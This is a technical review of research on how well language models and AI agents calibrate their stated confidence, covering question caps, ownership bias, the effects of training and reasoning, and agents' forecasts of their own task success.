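A user's attention is limited differently from money, since a question interrupts them even if it costs little to ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) capped the number of questions an agent could ask in customer-service tasks such as changing an order or finding a product. Required steps, such as confirming the user's identity, didn't count towards the cap. Simulated users held back some of their preferences until the agent asked. The agents decided for themselves when to ask, so the experiment tests a limit on questions to a person rather than a particular confidence rating.

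The researchers gave each question a score of 1, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable, for instance because the answer was already in the conversation. Another model assigned these extra points. Two people then compared conversations with the same number of questions and, excluding ties, found the one with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost, in points | Share kept of what asking adds |
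|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

These are averages over eight models, which had an average reward of 49.4 out of 100 with unlimited questions. The capped agents kept 86% to 94% of that reward, but this overstates how well the caps work. The agents earned much of the reward without asking anything, so the last column is a fairer measure. Still, the questions beyond the third were worth only about half as much per unit of attention as the average question.

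Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. A rule that had the model estimate how much it would learn from a question, and ask only if that exceeded a threshold, didn't reduce the cost. When the researchers combined this rule with a hard cap in a further test with three GPT models, the agents asked as often as with the cap alone, but their questions were less valuable and they earned 4.6 fewer points for the same cost. A harness that needs to limit interruptions should therefore count them itself, and it can also tell the agent how many remain. Liu and colleagues found that showing Gemini 2.5 Pro a running count of used and remaining tool calls raised its accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6%, although their limit applied to searches and page visits rather than questions.

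It helped to have the agent review each question before asking it, but only if the agent kept a record of the user's earlier answers. With that record, the demand on the user's attention fell by another 13% under the same cap, and the review removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, the review removed valuable and less valuable questions alike.

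The right cap on questions depends on the model. In one set of telecom tasks with no cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If a user would give up three points of reward to save one unit of attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. The best cap may also depend on how much users volunteer, which the researchers controlled through the simulated users' instructions. In the shopping tasks, asking too little was the bigger problem. Users held back about seven requirements on average, and even agents with no cap learned less than a third of them.

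## How biased stated confidence is on single questions, and why

Most evidence about bias in stated confidence comes from single questions, because they are easier to grade than an agent's steps. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities large models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions were fairly well calibrated. Tian and colleagues (2023) and Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied confidence that models put into words. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), those two papers found that chat models' written confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities but still tended to be too high.

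In later measurements, stated confidence ranges from about 50 points too high to more than 20 points too low, depending on the model and how hard the questions are.

### Recent measurements

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on about 6,300 questions, including logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and reading questions from the SAT, a test for college applicants. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% right.

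Other researchers have tested newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values off images of charts. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models could tell AI-generated portraits from natural ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and then try to settle them.

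| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Success rate | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% | +52 |
| GPT-4o | LSAT logic puzzles | 86% | 36% | +50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AI-generated portraits | 88% | 58% | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Charts | 98% | 84% | +14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 98% | 97% | +1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 89% | 97% | −8 |
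| o3 | SAT reading questions | 76% | 98% | −22 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures where they are available.)

The result for the conjectures partly reflects how Khaitan and colleagues chose them. They had the model pick problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimates. Its ratings were far too high but still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.714.

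The chart quiz had only 34 questions, each in three variants, so one misreading could count three times. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also nearly unbiased on the portraits, where its average confidence rating was 0.1 points above its accuracy, while most of the models tested a month earlier were overconfident. It still gave its wrong answers high ratings, on average only 8.5 points below those for its right answers.

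Newer models aren't always less biased, however. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, with 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

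Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. One type had answers that were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models usually stated 25% confidence on these questions but guessed right more often than that.

Bias is much larger on Humanity's Last Exam. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* measures calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. When the benchmark came out, models got less than 10% right and had errors above 80 points. The top model on the current leaderboard gets 54.8% right with an error of 39, and the second gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 46.4% right with an error of 51. A model with that accuracy would have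 the same error if it stated about 97% confidence in every answer.

The benchmark accounts for some of this overconfidence. It included only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions that models answer confidently but wrongly. Some of the official answers were also wrong. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected them, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49.

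### Why bias that varies with difficulty is worse

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, which varies a question's difficulty while keeping the rest of it the same. The model gets a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at which they will die, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability. For predictions within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the real figure was 9.6%. For predictions within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%. Their confidence therefore rose by 46 percentage points between the hardest and easiest versions, less than the 82-point rise in their chance of being right.

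People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy estimate of accuracy. Someone who can only partly tell how hard a question is will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A model's average overconfidence therefore depends on the mix of questions in the test, so the nine points that Michael and colleagues found could differ on another test.

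On LifeEval, the bias varies with the difficulty of the prediction, so an engineer can't correct it by subtracting the same amount from every rating. Subtracting nine points would leave ratings on the hardest predictions almost 16 points too high and make ratings on the easiest ones more than 20 points too low.

A steeper correction could fix the ratings on LifeEval, because they rise as the questions get easier. But a single correction can't work across different kinds of question when the model's confidence is similar and its accuracy is very different. Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 81% confidence on the LSAT puzzles and 84% on the SAT reading questions, but it got 42% of the puzzles and 98% of the reading questions right.

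GPT-4o stated higher confidence on the puzzles (86%) than on the reading questions (79%), although it got only 36% of the puzzles right and 93% of the reading questions. A harness that reviewed its lowest-confidence answers would tend to pick the reading questions, which were mostly right already. An agent's task also mixes easy and hard steps, so its stated confidence may be most inflated on the steps where errors are most likely.

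### Ratings that hardly vary

Small models often give nearly the same rating to everything. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers but got only 57.2% right. Its ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. A measure based on the probabilities of the first token reached 0.701, and the best of several simple classifiers that used the model's internal activations reached 0.837. So the token probabilities and activations contained information about the model's errors that its ratings left out.

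*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found a different problem in the stated ratings of a larger, 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. They were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. Predictions rated at 75% were right 44% of the time, and those rated at 93% were right 70%. A classifier on the model's activations had about the same AUROC as the ratings, 0.76, but its calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the ratings.

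Asking for a number may itself contribute to overconfidence. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes but not in the white one. The model should then be unsure whether the pencil is in the blue one. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it answered in a sentence and in 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave a 5 in 80% of cases.

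The last figure may make the model look worse than it is, because the model wrote its rating without first giving an answer. A model that was certain nobody could know where the pencil was might also write 5.

Large models' confidence ratings can also be uninformative when the task is unusual. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could recognize a teenager's writing. Five of them were no more accurate, or even less accurate, when they were more confident. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so a rating was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

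### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after this second stage on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The calibration error of the token probabilities averaged 0.06 before the second stage and 0.19 after. It rose to 0.22 when the researchers also used the chat format, which divides text into user and assistant messages. Accuracy improved by about five points overall.

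Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even before the second stage. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options separately, the calibration error averaged 0.39 for the pretrained models and 0.61 for the chat models. These figures include ratings for wrong options, so they aren't comparable with errors for answers that a model chose itself. Pretrained models therefore seem to be well calibrated in their token probabilities but not in the numbers they write.

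This comparison doesn't show which part of the later training worsens calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training on example answers tends towards calibrated confidence, while training with rewards leads to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe work by Leng and colleagues (2025) that suggests one possible reason. It found that reward models, which score answers during training, often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right, so a model can earn a higher score by sounding more certain.

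Reward training probably doesn't make overconfidence inevitable. Developers now use it on nearly all leading models, yet Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 gave confidence ratings that were too low in the tests above.

### More confidence in its own answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own, which they call ownership bias. To test this, they presented all four options for each MMLU question in turn, either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The content was the same in both conditions, and the model hadn't chosen most of the answers attributed to it.

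On average, stated percentages were 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's. The difference was almost 27 points when the model chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

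The prompts for percentages also differed in that one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which may explain some of the gap. Either way, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if the models were simply flattering the user.

The effect varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, it was 11 points. On questions without answer options, including school mathematics, the average effect was between 8 and 17 points.

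The remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message and ask for the rating there. For stated percentages, this lowered the calibration error on MMLU by 0.18 on average, without retraining. An agent that rates an action in the same reply is always rating its own, so the harness would need to make a separate call. The gain may also be smaller for agents, because when Li and colleagues showed a search agent's record to a fresh copy of the model, the ratings followed much the same pattern as before.

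Ownership bias fits Kumaran's finding that a model's stated confidence follows its commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. If that explains the bias, part of the stated confidence reflects the fact that the model has already given an answer.

### The components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked inside two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the parts that push ratings up. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers proceeded as follows:

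1. They took conversations in which the model had given a wrong answer, and made a copy of each with the correct answer in its place.
2. In both versions, they measured how strongly the model leaned towards a high rating. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a raw score $z$. With $H$ for six high ratings from 70 to 99 and $L$ for six low ones from 0 to 30, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{c\in H} z_c - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c\in L} z_c$$

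3. They kept the cases in which the model had been confident in its wrong answer and the correct answer made this measure drop sharply. In these cases, the model trusted its own mistake more than the truth.
4. They estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference.
5. They removed the most important connections to test whether the lean towards high ratings disappeared.

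Removing 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, cut the lean towards high ratings by 74% to 79%. The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions. This suggests that the inflation comes from a general mechanism in each model rather than from particular topics.

The researchers then shifted the output of the ten most important components while the model was writing its rating. On one set of questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The error also fell for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 0.647 to 0.068.

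When the researchers made the shift slightly stronger for Llama, however, the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161, even though the calibration error fell from 0.063 to its lowest value, 0.020. The answers were already fixed, so the stronger shift probably made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Mazzaccara and colleagues found that doubt in words and doubt in numbers may depend on different parts of a model. Qwen3-4B expressed certainty by default, and a small group of internal features (patterns of activity identified by an analysis tool) produced expressions of doubt. Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have said "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. It is unclear whether large models work the same way, and an engineer can use this method only with access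 to a model's internals.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Findings differ on whether models' ratings are less biased when they reason at length before answering. In Michael and colleagues' tests on LifeEval, models sold as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for chat models. Their ratings also followed the real probabilities much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, against 0.48. They rounded less too, giving a multiple of 5% in 61% of cases, compared with 91% for chat models.

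The two groups differ in more than reasoning, though, and some of the reasoning models seem to have memorized the life tables. A separate judge model found strong signs of this in about 71% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still had an error of only 0.04. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also 39 points overconfident on the LSAT puzzles, so reasoning models aren't always well calibrated.

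Comparing a single model at different levels of reasoning effort is more informative. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Some of the improvement over low effort may come from more correct answers rather than better calibration, since both lower the Brier score.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no consistent benefit from more reasoning effort. They asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning effort. More reasoning made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but they didn't contain the true value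 significantly more often. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Two other papers argue that long reasoning makes overconfidence worse. Lacombe and colleagues, cited by Hobor and colleagues, found that accuracy fell sharply with larger reasoning budgets while confidence stayed high. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) suggests that a model settles on an answer early and then mostly produces arguments for it.

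Their own data hardly support this. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report overconfidence of more than 25 points at every level. Both results can't be correct, because ECE can't be smaller than the average overconfidence and so would have to be above 0.25.

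Some reasoning therefore seems better than very little, at least for GPT-5, but there is no good evidence that the highest setting improves calibration further. These studies all varied how much the model reasoned before answering, so they don't directly test a model that reasons only about its rating. Because reasoning can make up most of the cost of a separate check, it is worth testing whether it improves the ratings before paying for it at every step.

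## How well agents predict their own success

Agents that rate their chance of completing a whole task are usually too optimistic, often by 30 percentage points or more. How well the ratings separate successes from failures varies much more. They did little better than chance on hard coding tasks, but fairly well in simulated shops and households. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the newest model studied is Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026.

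### Before and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, three leading models from late 2025. Each worked on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. The tasks are fairly large, averaging 107 changed lines across four files. A second agent running on the same model, which could read files and search the code but couldn't run anything, estimated the chance of success.

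Before the work, this rater received only the task description and the existing code. After the work, it also received the proposed patch (the set of code changes). In a further version, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average rating before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
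| Average rating after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average rating after hunting for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after hunting for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The ordinary ratings given after the work were 34 to 55 points too high and ranked the patches little better than chance. Across the three models, 72% of failed patches got a rating of at least 70%, so a harness that reviewed only patches rated below 70% would have missed most failures.

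The AUROC figures are rough because they come from only 100 tasks, and Gemini succeeded on just 22 of them. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC of 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so its ratings might be useful for telling successes from failures, or might be no better than guessing. The overconfidence, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

All three models ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly more accurately before attempting them than afterward, even though less information was available beforehand. None of these differences is statistically significant. The models also worked on the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be.

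Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the rater. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the rater estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine. The rater raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

Taking the higher of the two ratings for each task gave the best AUROC for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also the most overconfidence (44 and 46 points). Taking the lower rating reduced both overconfidence and AUROC. A developer who chose the better-calibrated rule would therefore get the one that is worse at identifying failures.

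On a sample of 25, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. A tendency to favour its own patches could explain GPT's ratings, but not Gemini's. GPT solved more tasks, so both raters may have been responding partly to better work. All four averages were far above either model's success rate.

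### Doubt midway through

Kaddour and colleagues also had the rater look at the unfinished work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps.

| | Average rating at 25%, 50% and 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but this was not a useful warning of failure because it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. The average ratings for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's ratings fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points), so a harness that stopped runs after a steep drop would have tended to stop the wrong ones. Gemini's AUROC rose to 0.64, but with only 22 successes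 that may be luck.

The ratings may fall because a half-finished patch looks flawed, whether or not the agent is about to fix it. Falling ratings can make calibration look better. GPT's calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last of these points because its average rating moved closer to its success rate, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both.

The drop also makes a fixed threshold hard to use. If a harness reviewed Claude's work whenever the rating was below 50%, it would review far more runs late in the task than early on, largely regardless of which ones were failing.

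### Does hunting for bugs add information?

The bug-hunting prompt worked well in one task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The agent had to make a search return an additional identifier, and it added one line to the list of fields to fetch. The patch failed, though the ordinary rater had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter noticed that the code that assembles the results would still leave the field out, and gave the patch 25%.

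This kind of review took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 on average, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary one. It reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points, and the share of failed patches rated at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%.

However, a prompt that simply lowered all the ratings would also reduce overconfidence, even if the rater found no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the ratings fell for successful and for failed patches.

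| | Fall for successful patches | Fall for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the prompt lowered every rating by about the same amount and added no information. Recalibrating the ordinary ratings with a fitted S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunter, and saves the extra 29 cents per review. But the ratings' AUROC is only 0.58, so most of the corrected ratings would have to be close to 35%, GPT's overall success rate, and would be little help in choosing which patches to review.

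Gemini's and Claude's ratings fell more for failed patches than for successful ones, which suggests that the search for bugs found real problems. But differences this large would arise by chance fairly often (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they are all too optimistic. Counting any rating above 50% as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction before work began for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

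### Learning from failed contracts

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on models released between 2024 and late 2025. In the simplest, a model read each of 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated its chance of solving it before trying. The researchers turned off reasoning so that a model couldn't work out the solution before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and tended to rank the tasks better. GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

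The contract game, in which a model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a wrong one, also tested whether models learn from failure. Each run offered nine contracts in a row. The earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the model's context, and the model could solve half of the tasks on average. If it accepts a share $a$ of the contracts it can fulfil and a share $b$ of those it can't, its average profit per contract in dollars is

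$$\frac{a-b}{2}$$

Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does accepting half of the contracts at random. Perfect judgement earns 50 cents per contract.

Over 512 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 (the October 2024 version) learned to accept about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success fell only a little, and its AUROC didn't improve. It earned more because it became pickier and began to use its existing ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit.

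The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) also improved their profits considerably. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was larger. Even after a series of contracts in which they could not do half the tasks, all models estimated their average chance of success at above 50%.

The conditions were favourable for learning. The prompt told the models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. The tasks should also have been easier to tell apart than an ordinary mix, because every model in the original set had solved 271 of them and none had solved the other 193. A harness could get much of the same benefit by raising its own threshold after failures, without relying on the model to learn from them.

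### A rating after every tool call

In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave agents 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of solving the problem with the calls it had left. After submitting its solution, it gave a final rating. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the problem.

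| Model | Released | Overconfidence during the task | AUROC of the final rating compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Fell substantially | Higher |
| o1 | December 2024 | No substantial fall | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No substantial fall | Higher |
| GPT-5.1 without reasoning | November 2025 | No substantial fall | Higher |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | November 2025 | No substantial fall | No significant gain |
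| Claude Sonnet models up to 4.5 | Up to September 2025 | Rose | No significant gain |

GPT-4o was the weakest at solving the problems, but it was the only model that became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than models without reasoning.

The Sonnet models' ratings became more informative early in the task and less informative later. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, which helped separate those problems from the ones they would fail. But confidence on the problems they would fail also kept rising slowly, and the late ratings separated the two groups less well than the first ratings had. For several Sonnet models, the ratings improved again when the model reflected on its submitted solution. Asking these models once early on and once after submission might be more useful than asking at every step in between.

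Claude's confidence rose during the work in this experiment but fell steeply in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, tasks and raters. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself, partway through its work. Kaddour and colleagues showed the unfinished work to a separate agent and asked it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. An agent that has just made progress may rate its chances higher than an outside reader would. In both experiments, though, a change in Claude's confidence late in the task was a poor guide to the outcome. But Li and colleagues found that the final ratings of web research agents can be very informative.

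### Search tools and code tools

The tools an agent uses may also affect its bias. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs the agent's programs and returns the results. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from September 2024, in three set-ups: without tools, with tools and a prompt explaining them, and after reinforcement learning on using the tools. They measured the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three.

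| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident in them when it used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A program can crash, which alerts the agent that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and the agent may mistake a page that mentions the right words for evidence.

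This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the tool, because the search questions were about facts, the code questions were about maths, and the two agents had different training. Without tools, the model was already 97% confident in its wrong maths answers, so its confidence could hardly have gone up. After the fall, it was still 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers. The measure also leaves out right answers, so it can't show whether the agent became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

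Code tools don't prevent overconfidence. On the AIME 2024 problems, the trained code agent had a calibration error of 0.69, about as bad as the worst result for the same model with search (0.70). The coding agents that Barkan and colleagues tested could run commands and Python programs, but the Sonnet models still became more overconfident as they worked.

Xuan and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by training the agent with a reward for accurate confidence as well as right answers. A simple reward gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence rating. But a right answer with 0% confidence then scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. With this reward, the larger Qwen2.5-7B became well calibrated on a set of short factual questions, but its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 24.4%.

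Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart. With $c$ for the stated confidence and two positive constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the agent earns

$$\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\left(1-(1-c)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\beta_2 c^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A right answer now always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. On the same questions, accuracy stayed at 40.9%, while the calibration error fell from 0.441 with ordinary training to 0.150 and AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.837. So this training improved both calibration and the ranking, which an order-preserving correction can't change. It helped less on hard maths, where the code agent's calibration error on AIME 2024 fell only to 0.57. The method requires training the model, which most users of commercial models can't do in this way.

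### Shops, households and websites

Agents can be very overconfident and still tend to give their successful attempts higher confidence ratings than their failed ones. Matsnev's study of agents that ask for clarification also recorded each run's final confidence rating for five models released between August 2025 and early 2026. All five were overconfident in every setting. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the tasks and the prompt.

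With a plain confidence prompt, however, AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87 in the simulated web shop and between 0.76 and 0.90 on household tasks. GPT-5.1 had a calibration error of 0.48 in the shop but an AUROC of 0.86. Its bias was about as large as the coding agents', but its ratings were much more useful for finding failures.

Results were less stable on REAL, a set of tasks on copies of 11 real websites. GPT-5.1's AUROC was 0.42 with the plain prompt, slightly worse than guessing. It was 0.71 when the agent could see its earlier ratings and 0.73 when it also rated how incomplete the request was. Each result comes from at most 100 tasks, so part of this spread may be noise.

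The high scores on household tasks are weak evidence that agents can judge their own success, because run length also predicts it. An agent that succeeds tends to finish early, while one that fails often wanders until its steps run out. When Matsnev ignored GPT-5.1's ratings and scored shorter runs higher, the AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.85 for the agent's final rating. Multiplying the ratings from all steps gave 0.91, but multiplying random numbers gave 0.92, because longer runs have more factors and so a smaller product.

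A harness could therefore have predicted failure on these tasks by counting steps, at no cost. In the shop, the agent's final confidence rating predicted success better than run length did (0.86 against 0.74). A developer should compare the two before paying for confidence checks. Running out of steps may also help explain why agents find it harder to predict their success in coding. A household agent that has run out of steps can see that it hasn't finished, but a coding agent ends with a patch that looks complete whether or not it works.

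### Better instructions and real feedback

An agent's overconfidence also depends on what the user tells it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents scientific tasks, such as estimating the distances of galaxies from images. The agent had to find a suitable specialist model on its computer, work out how to run it, and submit the results. Some agents got only the task, while others were also told which specialist model to use, how to call it, or the full procedure. In half of the set-ups, the agent had to predict its own score.

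The three Qwen3.5 models in the main experiment, all from 2026, overestimated their scores on average. Giving them more information reduced the error, and giving them the full recipe reduced it most. The extra information also raised their actual scores and lowered the cost.

The forecasts may have become more accurate because the agents did better at the task, not because they became better at judging themselves. On the galaxy task, about nine in ten completed runs failed to clearly beat a trivial guess when the agents had no extra information. With the full recipe, every completed run matched the specialist's published method. An agent that always expected to do well would be badly wrong without the extra information and right with the full recipe. This is still an improvement for the user, because helping an agent succeed may be the easiest way to make its optimistic forecasts accurate.

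Even when the prompt told agents not to submit until their own checks were convincing, only 22% of runs compared the answer with a reference, up from 19% without such a request. About three-quarters checked only the format. A tool that scored the submission against the correct solution roughly tripled the share of runs that used a reference and nearly eliminated the overestimation. For the medium-sized Qwen model, the average error fell from 0.093 to 0.002, measured as a share of the gap between the specialist's score and the score the model could achieve alone. The cost per run rose from about $0.25 to $0.36.

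No real system has a tool that knows the correct solution, and an agent that can look up its score should be able to predict it. A test on held-out examples would be more realistic but would presumably help less. Still, the result suggests spending money on a real test before prompts that ask for more care.

Wiedmann and colleagues also found that agents can place too much trust in a tool. On astronomy questions, the underlying model got 97% right by itself and the available specialist model got 67%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%. On medical exam questions, every run relied on a specialist that got 42% right, although the agent's own model could get 94%. A rating of how likely the agent is to run the specialist correctly would not reveal this mistake, because the mistake was choosing to run it.

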